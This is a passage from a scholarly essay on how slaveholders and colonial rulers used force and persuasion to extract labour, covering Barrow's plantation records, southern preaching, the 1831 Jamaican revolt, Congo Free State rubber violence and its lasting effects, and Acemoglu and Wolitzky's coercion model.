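But the 1840 census listed only 129 enslaved people on Barrow's plantation. If the same proportion worked, there were about 77 workers, and the result is

160 ÷ 77 ÷ 1.92 ≈ 1.1.

Minding the Campus' *Slavery Revisited* (2024) gives this corrected figure. San José State University gives 1.03, which is the result if the diary is taken to cover two full years.

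The historian Herbert Gutman objected to the choice of average as well as to the number of workers. Gutman (2003), in *Slavery and the Numbers Game*, which first appeared in 1975, asked how often Barrow had anybody whipped. Over two years, the calculation is

730 days ÷ 160 ≈ 4.56 days.

A worker whipped an average number of times would go most of a year between whippings, but during that year he might see or hear of about 80 whippings of other people. According to Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments*, Barrow often whipped people in public and made the other enslaved people watch. Gutman's figure is therefore more useful for estimating how strongly people believed in the threat, while the average per worker better measures how much pain each of them suffered.

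Neither figure measures how far Barrow depended on fear. An owner whose threats everyone believed would seldom have to carry them out, so a low count might mean that he was lenient or that his workers were terrified. A historian would need to know how many offences went unpunished to tell which, and Barrow could not record those he never discovered.

Nearly 80 percent of the reasons Barrow gave concerned poor work. He whipped 60 of his 77 field workers at least once, and the poor work continued. Macmillan treats this as evidence that whipping failed, but nobody knows how much more poor work there would have been without the whip, or whether Barrow was typical.

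Barrow also used shame and rewards. Just before Christmas 1839, he planned to exhibit Dennis, a man an overseer had recently caught, on a scaffold in a red flannel cap. He paid his workers more than $500 one Christmas and $700 another, but recorded no gifts or celebration in 1843 or 1844. Workers could hardly have counted on rewards that depended on the owner's finances, which supports Gutman's view that Barrow had no regular system of incentives.

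### Preaching, literacy and paternalism

Unlike most Jamaican planters, many southern slaveholders wanted enslaved people to hear that slavery was right. Thomas Bacon, an Anglican clergyman in colonial Maryland, told enslaved listeners that their masters were God's overseers, and that if they wronged their masters, God would punish them in the next world. His sermon both defended the master's right to rule and threatened punishment. Someone who believed that God was watching would expect every offence to come to light, including those an overseer could not see.

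Charles Colcock Jones, a Presbyterian minister and slaveholder in Georgia, published a catechism for enslaved people in the 1830s. It taught them to honour their masters and to try to please even a master who punished too much. It also listed duties masters owed them. Pupils learned the answers by ear, so nobody had to teach them to read. Jones recorded that half of a large congregation walked out in 1833 when he preached on Paul's letter to Philemon and condemned running away.

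Several states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read or write. South Carolina banned teaching them to write in 1740. Someone who could write could forge the pass an enslaved person needed to travel. Most bans on teaching reading came around 1830. By then an antislavery pamphlet by David Walker, a free Black man in Boston, was circulating in the South, and in August 1831 Nat Turner, a preacher who could read, led a revolt in Virginia. North Carolina's legislators had justified their 1830 ban by saying that literacy tended to make slaves dissatisfied and rebellious. They wanted to stop enslaved people from reading arguments against slavery and learning that others were ready to resist it. Kentucky never passed such a ban, and elsewhere some owners ignored the law and taught enslaved people to read the Bible.

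Eugene Genovese argued in *Roll, Jordan, Roll* (1974) that southern slaveholders won partial acceptance of their rule through what he called paternalism. In his account, owners regarded enslaved people's labour as a fair return for protection and care. Enslaved people accepted that the two sides had duties to each other, but they treated as rights what owners considered favours, such as a garden plot or a free Sunday. This let them insist that they were human beings with claims on their owners, but it also tied each of them to a particular white family and made it harder for them to act together. Genovese saw a similar mixture in their religion. According to *The Meaning of Faith* (1976), an essay about his work, belief in salvation gave enslaved people a sense of integrity and collective worth.

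Critics disputed Genovese's account of both owners and enslaved people. James Oakes argued in *The Ruling Race* (1982) that most slaveholders owned few people, moved often and cared mainly about making money, so few resembled Genovese's patriarch. Walter Johnson's *Soul by Soul* (1999), a history of the New Orleans slave market, described owners who said they cared for people they were willing to sell. Gutman, in a 1976 book on Black families, thought Genovese had overstated owners' influence on values that enslaved people had learned from their own kin.

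Oakes's objection matters less than it may seem, because a minority of large owners held a big share of the enslaved population. Johnson's is more damaging, because a bargain of mutual duties means little if one side can sell the other's children. The biggest difficulty is Scott's point about outward compliance. Enslaved people had good reason to sound grateful in front of their owners, and many of the former slaves interviewed in the 1930s were very old and had white interviewers.

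The Civil War provides better evidence, because it weakened the owners' power to punish. Hundreds of thousands of people fled to the Union army, including some whose owners had thought them devoted. Genovese himself wrote about the owners' shock. He could reply that people who had accepted a master's authority in exchange for protection had no obligation to stay once he could no longer protect them. But if so, their acceptance lasted only about as long as the master's power, and it would have been of little use to a ruler who had lost the means to punish.

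### The rising of 1831–32

Jamaica's last great slave revolt began on 27 December 1831. Its main organiser, Samuel Sharpe, was an enslaved Baptist deacon who could read. He and many others believed that the king had already freed them and that the planters were withholding their freedom. Sharpe wanted people to refuse to work after Christmas unless their owners paid them, but some of his followers prepared to fight. As many as 60,000 of the island's roughly 300,000 enslaved people may have taken part. The rebels killed 14 whites. Troops and militia killed about 200 people, and the courts sentenced more than 300 to death.

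The rumour was false but plausible, because politicians in London were discussing emancipation and Jamaican planters denounced them in public, where servants could hear. Similar rumours that planters were withholding freedom had spread before the revolts in Barbados in 1816 and Demerara in 1823. Only days before Christmas, Jamaica's governor published a royal proclamation denying the story.

If the king had freed the enslaved people, the planters had no right to their work, even under British law. The king's soldiers would also have no reason to attack them, and some rebels expected the troops not to intervene. Since everybody had heard the same story, each person could expect many others to stop work. The rumour therefore affected what people believed about the planters' legitimacy, the threat of force and what others would do. The rebels of 1760 had hoped to force the whites to make terms,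 whereas many of the rebels of 1831 thought the king had taken their side. Their respect for his authority made them more willing to defy their owners.

Much of the evidence comes from prisoners facing execution and from missionaries, whom planters blamed for the revolt. Both had reason to describe the rebels as loyal subjects who had made a mistake, so their accounts may be biased. The authorities again used punishment as a warning to others. Brown notes that two Methodist ministers saw 13 convicted rebels leave the town of Lucea for execution in the countryside.

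### Which beliefs the measures targeted

The table sorts the main measures by the belief each was most likely meant to change. The motives are partly inferred, since few owners wrote them down.

| Measure | Where | Main belief targeted | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flogging and Derby's dose | Jamaica | Threat: punishment will be terrible | 28 people still ran away from Egypt in 1756 |
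| Mutilating suicides | Barbados, Jamaica | Threat: death is no escape | Ligon reported success; Brown is doubtful |
| Grave-dirt oaths | Jamaica | Threat: thieves will be found out | None beyond Leslie's description |
| Reproving masters in secret | Saint-Domingue | Threat, perhaps legitimacy | None |
| Patrols and militia marches | Jamaica after 1760 | Threat: flight and revolt will fail | Fewer runaways from Thistlewood, but he had changed farms |
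| Banning obeah | Jamaica | Threat, and whether others will rise | Courts were still trying cases in 1818 |
| Public whipping | Louisiana | Threat: bad work will be punished | Bad work continued |
| Christmas gifts | Louisiana | Self-interest: obedience pays | Disputed |
| Banning lessons in reading | US South | Legitimacy, and whether others will rise | Unclear |
| Sermons and catechisms | US South | Legitimacy, and God's punishment | Half of one congregation walked out |

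Only the southern measures were clearly meant to affect belief in legitimacy.

### Why the South preached more

Language and turnover explain the planters' behaviour in Jamaica in the 1750s well, but not their behaviour later. Britain ended its slave trade in 1807, and by the 1820s most enslaved Jamaicans were island-born and spoke a form of English. Missionaries preached to them, but many planters opposed this, and white mobs destroyed chapels after the revolt of 1831–32. In Barbados, most enslaved people were island-born even earlier, well before 1800, yet planters did little to convert them.

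Some planters may not have expected to stay long enough to benefit from persuasion. Edward Trelawney, governor of Jamaica in the 1740s, complained that planters could see ruin coming but thought they might "sell out and get Home first". Most southern owners, by contrast, already lived in the place they considered home. Trelawney knew the planters well, but he was writing a polemic and criticising their neglect of security in general. Owners who would not obey laws meant to keep them alive were probably also unwilling to pay for sermons, but this is only an inference.

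The white share of the population probably mattered too. Religious meetings let people talk to one another and find leaders, and Sharpe organised his strike through them. Such meetings were more dangerous to slaveholders in Jamaica than in most of the South, where whites were a majority. But Jones preached in Liberty County, Georgia, where enslaved people greatly outnumbered whites. Whites there could expect help from the rest of the state, which weakens this counterexample.

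The timing of the southern campaign suggests that owners were responding to their religion and to outside criticism. Southern slaveholders had lived among English-speaking enslaved people for generations before missions to the slaves expanded greatly in the 1830s. By then many owners were evangelical Protestants, and northern abolitionists were calling them sinners. Preaching to slaves let them answer the charge. If this is right, much of the preaching was meant to satisfy white people, and owners might have paid for it even if it had no effect on the enslaved. This explanation has better evidence than the others, since ministers such as Jones told owners that religious instruction was their Christian duty. But they also promised that it would make slaves more obedient, so it is hard to say which argument persuaded owners.

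Southern owners could force people to work without their goodwill, yet many supported preaching anyway. An overseer could weigh the cotton each person had picked, so picking was no harder to check than cane cutting, and Barrow whipped people for falling short. Southern owners may have needed more goodwill than Jamaican planters did, since the import ban of 1808 made each worker harder to replace. But the ban gave them a reason to keep enslaved people alive, and much less of a reason to care whether those people thought slavery was just. Jamaican planters may still have been silent partly because they didn't need goodwill, but the comparison with the South gives little direct evidence for this.

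## Forced rubber collection in the Congo Free State

Men who gathered wild rubber in the Congo went into the forest for days at a time, where no overseer could stand behind them and whip them for working slowly, as one could in Jamaica's cane fields. Officials and companies therefore used force in the villages, where the men's families lived and where the men had to return. They called the work a tax, but there is little sign that they tried to convince the villagers that they owed it.

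### Land, companies and quotas

Leopold had promised other European governments that the Congo would be open to free trade. But in 1891 and 1892 he claimed for the state all "vacant" land, meaning land that Africans were not farming, and everything that grew on it. This included most of the rubber forest. The historian Roes (2010) points out in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo* that the state could not separate people from the land. It enforced its claim by banning the sale of what the land produced.

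The state also held that Africans should pay for their own administration and, since there was no money economy, that they should pay in labour. Roes writes that the two principles together legally turned much of the country into an enormous plantation.

The British campaigner Edmund Dene Morel thought the land claim caused everything that followed. In *King Leopold's Rule in Africa* (1904), he argued that Europeans who recognised African ownership would have to buy rubber from the people who gathered it. A state that already owned the rubber had no reason to buy it, and could get people to bring it in only by enslaving them. Roes replies that the law cannot explain how violent the system became. Colonial officials later forced Congolese farmers to grow cotton, and that system was just as coercive but did not produce the same culture of violence.

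Demand for rubber rose sharply after the invention of the pneumatic tyre, and the state had too few officials to collect it all. In 1892 it granted the basin of the Maringa and Lopori rivers to the Anglo-Belgian India Rubber Company, or ABIR, and the Mongala basin to the Société Anversoise. The economists Lowes and Montero report in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (2021) that the state took 2 percent of the two companies' profits, that Leopold held a majority stake in both, and that the companies had their own militias and could call on the Force Publique, the state's army.

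Each company set up posts with one or two European agents, who earned more if they collected more rubber. An agent counted the adult men in the surrounding villages and gave each man a quota of about four kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks. The villages also had to feed the post. Most of the rubber came from a delicate vine, *Landolphia*, and untapped vines became harder to find. Around Baringa, men spent about 10 of every 14 days in the forest.

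In November 1903 a state decree limited forced labour to 40 hours a month. A man who worked ten days in every fourteen, at eight hours a day, would work about 174 hours a month, more than four times the limit. But the decree also let officials convert hours into quantities of produce, and the administration in Brussels made clear that revenue should keep rising.

### Sentries and hostages

The companies recruited most of their armed sentries from other parts of the Congo because they expected outsiders to be more willing to hurt the villagers. A new post had between 25 and 80 sentries with rifles, and another 65 to 100 sentries with muzzle-loading guns lived in the villages around it. When a man fell short of his rubber quota, the sentries whipped him with a hippopotamus-hide whip called the *chicotte*, burned him with a tree resin called gum copal, or killed him. They also held a man's relatives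 until he delivered his quota. The companies imprisoned chiefs too, including 44 from the villages around a single post who were in prison in July 1902.

Whipping a man required catching him, and one who had disappeared into the forest might think his chance of being caught, the *p* in *p* × *s* > *g*, was quite low. If the sentries held his wife hostage, they could punish him through her without finding him. As long as he cared what happened to her, his *p* was then close to one.

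He also had to expect that bringing the rubber would save her and himself. Casement and Engohahe's *Victims of Belgian Congo Atrocities*, a textbook extract, suggests that he could not count on this. David Engohahe, a member of the Bolia people, described a "State man" who stretched the rubber that villagers brought and rejected any that split. If the rubber was bad, the official might shoot 5 men out of 25, or 20 out of 50, and send the others back to the forest for more.

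Punishing people who have obeyed weakens a threat. Let *c* be the chance that a man who gathers rubber suffers the punishment anyway. Disobedience then adds only *p* − *c* to his danger, so the threat deters him when

(*p* − *c*) × *s* > *g*.

Suppose that *p* is 0.6, *s* is 100 and *g* is 50. If obedience makes a man safe, the left side is 60 and he gathers rubber. If he thinks that one in five of those who gather it will be shot, the left side falls to 40 and he is better off running. Engohahe said many people did flee. Companies tried to prevent this by keeping village censuses and holding chiefs responsible for men who left.

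The textbook presents Engohahe's account as part of the British consul Roger Casement's report, but cites a 1971 article by the historian Roger Anstey as the source. Engohahe was probably speaking a generation after the events, since he said that "our immediate forefathers" could not eat their garden produce because the official kept it for his soldiers. His round numbers are better evidence of how people remembered the danger than of how many men the official shot.

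When a village repeatedly missed its quota, the state or the company sent an expedition. Roes writes that these expeditions routinely massacred people and burned crops and houses. Officials called the expeditions *promenades*, or walks, and rarely recorded the deaths.

### Cartridges and hands

One ABIR post received 17,600 rifle cartridges in 1903. To stop soldiers from wasting ammunition, their superiors made them produce a human hand for every cartridge they used. European agents collected the hands, which had been smoked to preserve them.

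Soldiers had to account for their cartridges with severed hands because officers could not see how the cartridges were used and did not trust the soldiers to tell them. The practice must have terrified villagers, but its stated purpose was to control the soldiers. It also gave a soldier who had missed, or who had used a cartridge to hunt, a reason to cut off the hand of someone he had not killed. This may explain why some survivors were missing hands.

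A judicial inquiry into another rubber company, the Mpoko, found a constant ratio between the ammunition the company used and the rubber it harvested. The Mpoko used methods similar to ABIR's, and Roes cites research that treats it as an example of how Leopold's system spread abroad. But it worked in the French Congo under a French concession, outside Leopold's state and army, and rubber trees were more common there than in the Free State, where gatherers relied on vines. The ratio therefore cannot simply be applied to ABIR.

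If terror worked mainly through reputation, the ratio of cartridges to rubber should have fallen over time, as villagers learned from early killings what to expect and the company needed fewer cartridges for each ton. A constant ratio suggests that the company had to keep shooting to keep the threat credible. But each ton may also have required more force as rubber became scarcer, which would cancel out any benefit from the company's reputation. Or managers may have handed out cartridges in proportion to the rubber they expected, in which case the ratio would reflect how they allotted cartridges more than how villagers responded to violence.

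### Casement and the Commission of Inquiry

Two official inquiries did the most to establish in Europe what was happening in the Free State. Casement, the permanent British consul there, conducted one of them in the Upper Congo in 1903, and Britain published his report early in 1904. Morel praised it as so free from bias that a machine might have written it. But he also thought any competent British official would have had to reach the same verdict, so his praise is a weak independent check on the report.

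The Commission of Inquiry is a better source. Leopold appointed it under pressure, and it had little reason to exaggerate his officials' crimes. It took evidence from African witnesses, and its report, published on 30 October 1905, upheld Casement's findings.

Lowes and Montero quote a witness who was a child when sentries tied the witness's father to a tree and shot him. The sentries cut off the mother's hands while she was alive and beheaded her two days later. Lowes and Montero credit Casement with collecting this testimony, but they cite Janssens, the name of the Commission's chairman, so it may come from the Commission's hearings instead.

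The reform campaign affected which crimes people remembered. Campaigners repeatedly showed photographs of mutilated people in print and in lantern lectures. Roes argues that this drew attention away from harms that occurred across a wider area, including hunger and sexual violence. Mutilation certainly happened, but the photographs are a poor guide to how common it was compared with other violence.

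### What villagers were supposed to believe

Free State officials defended forced labour on moral grounds. They claimed that it would teach lazy people to work and that colonial rule would end the slave trade, but they addressed these arguments mainly to Europeans. Roes notes that the regime also used negotiation and "persuasion or propaganda" in the Congo, so it did make some attempt to win consent, though he knew of no systematic study of how well these methods worked. In some districts, officials negotiated over tribute, and powerful African rulers could shift the burden onto weaker neighbours.

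The evidence is better for villages where companies stationed sentries. The head sentry, or *kapita*, recruited eight to ten bodyguards and humiliated the men whom villagers respected. He made the heads of lineages carry soil and rubbish alongside slaves. Sentries also took these men's wealth and married their wives and daughters.

This was belief management, but it worked mostly by undermining villagers' existing beliefs. The *kapita* did not need villagers to think he had a right to rule if he could show them that their own leaders were unable to protect them. The headmen kept some standing because people still believed they had important ties to the ancestors. Some sentries began to settle disputes, as the headmen had done. This might have won them some acceptance in time, but villagers may have gone to them only because nobody else could enforce a decision.

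The names people gave to officials suggest that few believed the state's claim to have freed them from slavery. According to Roes, the Mbole called Free State officials *Atama-Atama*, their old name for the slave raiders from whom the state had supposedly liberated them. In the Upper Congo, people called the state's representatives *Ipanga Ngunda*, "he who destroys the country". Such names are examples of what Scott called the hidden transcript. They don't show what everyone thought, but people who accepted the state's account of itself probably wouldn't have chosen them.

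Officials paid more attention to their reputation for force. Courts treated violence against Africans leniently, partly on the ground that Europeans had to maintain their power and prestige. When people at Inongo cut down rubber vines, the district commissioner Jules Jacques told a subordinate to warn them that if they cut another, he would "exterminate them to the last man". Carrying out the threat would have deprived the state of all the rubber those people might have gathered, so they had some reason to doubt it. Jacques evidently still thought it worth sending, and he included no argument that the vines belonged to the state.

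The Free State thus depended on rubber gatherers believing its threats and did little to convince them that its rule was legitimate. Roes's account of its finances offers one reason. The state had few officials in the interior and spent as little as it could, so it relied on raids, hostages and sentries. Sermons and schools would have cost money and taken years to have any effect, while Leopold wanted revenue at once. This explanation is plausible, but it means the Free State may have neglected persuasion because it was poor and impatient, as well as because it had little need for anyone's goodwill.

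### Effects a century later

Lowes and Montero wanted to know whether the concessions left lasting damage. A simple comparison between rubber districts and the rest of the country could mislead, because the two might have differed before the companies arrived. But Leopold's officials drew the borders of ABIR and Anversoise around river basins when Europeans knew little about the interior. Villages just inside and just outside a border should therefore have been similar in 1892, and any sudden difference at the border today is probably an effect of the concession. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity. In simplified form, the equation is

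outcome = *α* + *γ* × *Inside* + *f*(distance to the border) + controls,

where *Inside* is 1 for a village in a former concession and 0 otherwise. The function *f* allows for gradual change as one moves towards the border, and *γ* measures the jump at the border itself.

They used health and population surveys from 2007 and 2014, which covered about 4,300 people in 85 clusters within 100 kilometres of the borders. They also ran the comparison in narrower bands, about 42 to 65 kilometres wide on each side. Height was available for only 1,422 women and 1,314 children within 100 kilometres.

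| Outcome | Difference inside, 100 km | Difference inside, narrower band | Average, 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of education | −1.4 | −1.8 | 5.1 |
| Able to read | −15 points | −19 points | 47% |
| Wealth group, from 1 to 5 | −0.7 | −0.8 | 2.0 |
| Women's height for age, percentile | −9 | −11 | 26 |
| Children's height for age, percentile | −9 | −9 | 25 |

People inside the former concessions also scored about 26 percent lower on a measure of wealth based on the things they own, which does not mean they had 26 percent less money. The estimates are fairly imprecise. The standard error on the 1.4 years of education is 0.635, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 2.6 years.

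The two sides of the border had similar rainfall, soil and elevation, and, as far as the patchy records show, similar societies before 1892. River basins might differ from their surroundings for other reasons, so Lowes and Montero ran the same test on other major basins in the country, and most showed smaller effects. The results also held when they excluded everyone within 10 kilometres of the border, where the surveys' deliberate blurring of locations could have put people on the wrong side. They could not measure how many people moved during the rubber years, but they calculate that migration could explain the whole gap only if a great many of the most able people had left.

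To find out why the damage lasted, Lowes and Montero interviewed 520 people in Gemena, a town on the edge of the old Anversoise concession. Gemena was founded after the concession ended, so its people are migrants or descendants of migrants. They compared people whose ancestors came from inside the concession with those whose ancestors came from outside. Chiefs of the ancestral villages inside the concession were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected and more likely to have inherited their position. They also did less to maintain roads and schools and to settle disputes.

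Lowes and Montero suggest that the companies helped create this pattern by replacing uncooperative leaders with compliant ones and setting up ruling lineages. But in their data from before the concessions, nearly all the area's groups with records already had hereditary headmen on both sides of the border, so the companies probably did not introduce hereditary rule. Villages outside the concessions may have adopted elections later, while those inside did not, perhaps because the lineages that had gained power under the companies held on to it.

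The most unexpected result was that people with ancestors from inside the concession trusted others more, felt closer to them and were more supportive of sharing income. They also gave more away in an experiment. Lowes and Montero think villagers had to rely on one another when their chiefs could not protect them. For example, men of the same age group made pacts of friendship and mutual aid, which helped them when the search for rubber took them far from home. People who can rely on their neighbours also need a good chief less, so bad chiefs may last longer.

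Greater trust among villagers at the time would matter for the theory of terror, since Hume's usurper survived because his enemies did not know one another's minds. A company whose victims made pacts of mutual aid would have had to depend more on its guns. But interviews held more than a century after 1892 cannot show that villagers trusted one another more then. The trust may have developed after the companies left, and trusting a neighbour with money is different from trusting him to join a revolt.

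The results also cannot show which beliefs kept villagers obedient, because the concessions brought violence, compliant chiefs and a lack of investment together, and the border comparison measures their combined effect. The land outside the concessions also belonged to the Free State, which demanded food and porters there, and people there faced violence too. *γ* therefore measures the extra harm from living in a concession and probably understates the harm of Leopold's rule as a whole. The results do show that fourteen years of company rule had effects that have persisted through Belgian rule and independence.

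### The death toll

Lowes and Montero cite an estimate that 10 million people, about half the population, died between 1880 and 1920. The Free State existed only from 1885 to 1908. Roes calls those who accept figures of this size "maximalists". Their critics, among them the Belgian historian Jean Stengers, argue that the data are too poor to support any total and that some of the largest figures are based on guesses by the explorer Henry Morton Stanley.

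Estimates of the starting population vary so widely that halving it could mean a fall of 5 million people or of 10 million. The fall in population is also not the same as the number of deaths, since birth rates dropped and people moved away.

The two sides also disagree about what caused the deaths. Sleeping sickness and smallpox killed many people, and the critics hold that Europeans bore little responsibility for the epidemics. Roes answers that people were more vulnerable to disease because forced labour exhausted them and left their fields neglected, and because raids destroyed their food. The diseases also spread along the state's transport routes. He compares this with the wars in Congo after 1996, for which the International Rescue Committee attributed only 0.4 percent of 5.4 million deaths, or about 22,000, directly to violence.

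Roes thinks a firm total is impossible and would prefer studies of particular districts. His view seems right, because uncertainty about the total is no reason to doubt that the population fell severely in many places. The causes of death also help explain how the state ruled. A public execution could frighten a village into gathering rubber, but a death from smallpox would not make the sentries' threats more believable, even if forced labour had contributed to it.

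### Was the Congo exceptional?

Most accounts blame the violence on Leopold's greed and the legal system he created. Roes argues that this view owes a lot to the reformers, who needed to present the Free State as a distortion of colonial rule to win over supporters of colonialism. He attributes the violence to many causes. Slave raiders had already brought war to much of the region, and Free State officials copied their methods. Rival African groups used the state against one another. Other governments short of money, such as France's, also handed territory to concession companies, and the rubber boom brought similar abuses to the Amazon, which Casement later investigated.

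Roes accepts that Leopold mattered. The king pressed his subordinates relentlessly for more rubber, and the bonuses he allowed rewarded the worst of them. But Roes thinks a weak state, eager for revenue and unable to supervise production, could have become extremely violent under another ruler.

Lowes and Montero's results count against the version of this argument in which the violence came mainly from conditions across the whole region. Those conditions would not obviously explain such a large difference at a border that Leopold's officials drew on a map, so the concessions themselves must have made things worse. Roes could reasonably reply that what mattered was the companies' posts and sentries, which other colonial governments also used, rather than Leopold's character or legal theory. On this view, the Free State was an extreme case of a common colonial arrangement.

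### The end of the system

By 1905 almost no wild rubber remained in the upper Congo basin, and ABIR and Anversoise withdrew in 1906. Population loss and African resistance, including mutinies in the Force Publique, also helped end the system in some districts before Belgium took over.

Meanwhile, Leopold was losing the argument in Europe, despite paying for favourable publicity. Morel and his allies announced the Congo Reform Association in March 1904, soon after Casement's report appeared. The Commission's report then made the Congo a political issue in Belgium, which annexed the territory in 1908. Leopold had ruled the Congo without its people believing he had a right to, but he held it partly because other governments had recognised his claim. African witnesses helped undermine that recognition by telling consuls, missionaries and the Commission what his agents had done.

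Forced labour and killing continued after annexation, and in some areas, including the Kasai, people were still forced to collect rubber. *After Red Rubber*, by the historians Van Oost and Henriet, examines the Aruwimi district between 1908 and 1914, using monthly reports that its commissioners sent to the governor-general. In April 1910 a commissioner named Lund led soldiers against villages around the post of Lokilo whose people had refused to collect rubber. The soldiers reportedly killed 167 men, women and children. Three days after the operation ended, King Albert said in a speech near Brussels that Belgium now colonised by introducing "more dignified customs".

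Van Oost and Henriet found that the way officials reported and discussed such violence changed sooner. The new government also took closer control of the villages. Aruwimi had 55 official chiefs in 1908 and 293 chiefs and sub-chiefs by 1912. Their duties included helping to collect taxes and reporting anything unusual. Every African had to belong to a fixed chiefdom and needed the local official's permission to leave it.

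## Dependence on coerced labour

A ruler who lives off other people's work has to keep them from leaving and make them work, and he loses something when they die. This explains much of the violence on plantations and in the rubber districts, and the few limits on it. In Jamaica, patrols helped planters keep their workers from leaving. The Belgian government later made Africans get an official's permission to leave their chiefdoms, which also made it harder for them to avoid work by moving away.

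### Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models force as a way to make people accept work they would otherwise refuse. A producer has one worker, who has no money. The producer first chooses an amount of coercion, *g*, which the paper calls "guns" but which also covers guards, friendly courts and the confiscation of identity papers. He then offers the worker a reward if the work succeeds and threatens a punishment if it fails. If she refuses, he hurts her by the amount *g* before she escapes to her outside option, *ū*, which leaves her with *ū* − *g*.

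If she accepts, she chooses how hard to work. Her effort, *a*, is the chance that the work succeeds, and it costs her *c*(*a*), which rises more and more steeply as *a* approaches 1. A success is worth *V* to the producer (the price of the product times the quantity), and a failure is worth nothing. He can see whether the work succeeded but not how hard she tried. His expected profit is

*a* × (*V* − *w*) − the cost of coercion,

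where *w* is the reward for success. The lowest reward that will make her both accept the work and choose effort *a* is

*w* = (1 − *a*) × *c*′(*a*) + *c*(*a*) + *ū* − *g*,

where *c*′(*a*) is the rate at which the cost of effort rises. Each extra unit of coercion lets the producer cut the reward by one unit. He pays the reward only when the work succeeds, so coercion saves him more when the worker tries harder and succeeds more often. Effort and coercion therefore rise together.

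Acemoglu and Wolitzky derive their second proposition from this, that effort and coercion both rise with the value of output and fall when the worker's outside option improves or coercion gets more expensive.

For a worked example, suppose that effort costs −ln(1 − *a*), coercion costs *g*²/2 and the outside option is 0. Then (1 − *a*) × *c*′(*a*) is always 1, and the profit is

*a* × (*V* − 1 + ln(1 − *a*) + *g*) − *g*²/2.

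One more unit of coercion saves the producer *a* and costs him *g*, so he sets *g* equal to *a*. The best level of effort then satisfies

*V* = 1 − ln(1 − *a*) + *a*/(1 − *a*) − *a*.

When *a* is 0.8, the right side is 1 + 1.61 + 4 − 0.8 = 5.81. When *a* is 0.5, it is 1 + 0.69 + 1 − 0.5 = 2.19. As *a* falls towards zero, the right side falls towards 1, so a producer who values a success at 1 or less asks for no work and buys no guns.

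| Value of a success | Effort | Coercion | Reward for success | Punishment for failure | Worker's expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.81 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.81 | 3.19 | −0.8 |
| 2.19 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.81 | −0.5 |
| 1 or less | 0 | 0 | none | none | 0 |

The worker is worse off when her work is worth more. If a success is worth 5.81 rather than 2.19, her reward is larger, but she works much harder and the punishment for failure is about four times as severe. Even if she tries exactly as hard as the producer wants, she fails one time in five, so, like the Congolese men whose rubber split, she may be punished after doing what he asked.

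Without guns, the producer in the first row would still get an effort of about 0.77, but he would pay 2.47 for each success. Coercion adds little effort here. It mostly lowers what he pays, which raises his profit from 2.57 to 2.88. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that coercion always harms the worker more than it benefits the producer. Fogel and Engerman, who studied Barrow's whippings, found that slaves in the US South were productive. Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept this finding but deny that it made slavery efficient.

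The less obvious result is that the producer uses less force on people who have somewhere better to go. They need a larger reward, so the producer asks them for less effort and gains less from coercing them. If the worker in the second row had an outside option of 0.3 instead of 0, coercion would fall from 0.5 to about 0.43. Her welfare would rise from −0.5 to −0.13, which is more than the rise in her outside option.

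The model's *g* is the expected penalty for refusing, which corresponds to *p* × *s* in the inequality for deterrence, so it can rise even when punishments become less severe. Thomas Thistlewood may therefore fit the model, though he seems to be a counterexample. He gave up his most sadistic punishments after patrols had made it harder to run away from him, whereas the model predicts more coercion in that situation. If the chance of capture rose by more than the severity fell, the expected penalty for running away increased, as the model implies.

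### Force and persuasion together

In the model, the worker accepts, so the producer never has to inflict *g*. She has to expect that he would inflict it if she refused, and that he will pay the reward and carry out the punishment, but she doesn't have to think he has any right to her work.

The producer would still benefit from workers' belief in his legitimacy. If a worker came to feel that refusing was wrong, and the guilt was as bad for her as losing 0.3, the effect would be the same as lowering her outside option by 0.3. In the second row, coercion would rise from 0.5 to about 0.55, because the producer would ask for more effort and so could save more on rewards by using force. Acemoglu and Wolitzky do not discuss guilt, but their equations imply that a producer who persuades his workers that refusing is wrong will also use more force on them.

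In the earlier example, the ruler only wanted his 200 subjects to stay quiet, so more of either force or persuasion let him use less of the other. But a producer always wants more work, and anything that makes people work harder makes force more profitable. This may help explain why southern slaveholders paid for sermons without giving up the whip. It also weakens the inference that a regime that relies on force must have little use for persuasion.

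### What zero coercion means

Coercion is zero in the last row of the table because the producer has no use for the worker, and in this model force is used only to obtain work. A ruler may also use force to take land, drive people away or prevent a revolt, and what he gains from that does not depend on the value of their labour. People may therefore still be harmed when coercion in the model is zero. Colonial governments that wanted land more than labour were sometimes extremely violent.

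The worker in the model also cannot die. Acemoglu and Wolitzky add a fixed cost of obtaining a worker, such as her purchase price, and show that a higher cost makes a producer less likely to use coercion at all. In the first row, coercion raises profit by about 0.31, so a producer who had to pay more than that for a slave would do better to hire someone. But once he has paid, the price no longer affects how much force he uses. Real owners had to consider that they might have to pay again to replace a slave who died.

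### How rulers worsened the alternatives

A worker's outside option depends partly on what other employers do. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suppose that someone who escapes has a chance γ of falling into the hands of another coercive producer. If *u* is what she could earn among free employers and *G* is the average level of coercion, her outside option is

*ū* = *u* − *G* × γ/(1 − γ).

Suppose that *u* is 2 and *G* is 0.2. If half of those who escape end up with another coercive producer (γ = 0.5), the outside option is 1.8. If nine in ten do (γ = 0.9), it is 0.2. A producer who coerces more makes escape less attractive to other producers' workers, which leads those producers to coerce more. Thistlewood's white neighbours raised γ when they began to return one another's runaways.

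Owners also used the law to keep workers' alternatives poor, even after slavery ended. According to UCLA Anderson Review's account of research by the economists Christian Dippel, Avner Greif and Dan Trefler, former slave owners in the British West Indies turned to "legal coercion" after 1838 to keep people on the plantations. A small group of employers could control nearly all of an island's labour market, so a worker who quit had few other places to work.

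A shortage of workers does not reliably improve their position. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that slavery and serfdom are more likely where labour is scarce, because free workers are then expensive. Some historians, however, have credited scarcity after the Black Death with weakening serfdom in western Europe. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that both can be right. Scarcity encourages coercion by raising the price of what coerced workers produce, but discourages it by improving their alternatives. Serfs in western Europe could leave for towns. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns, and western buyers wanted its grain, so forced labour increased there when the population fell. This explanation is plausible, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer it as an untested interpretation.

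### Pain for heavy work, rewards for careful work

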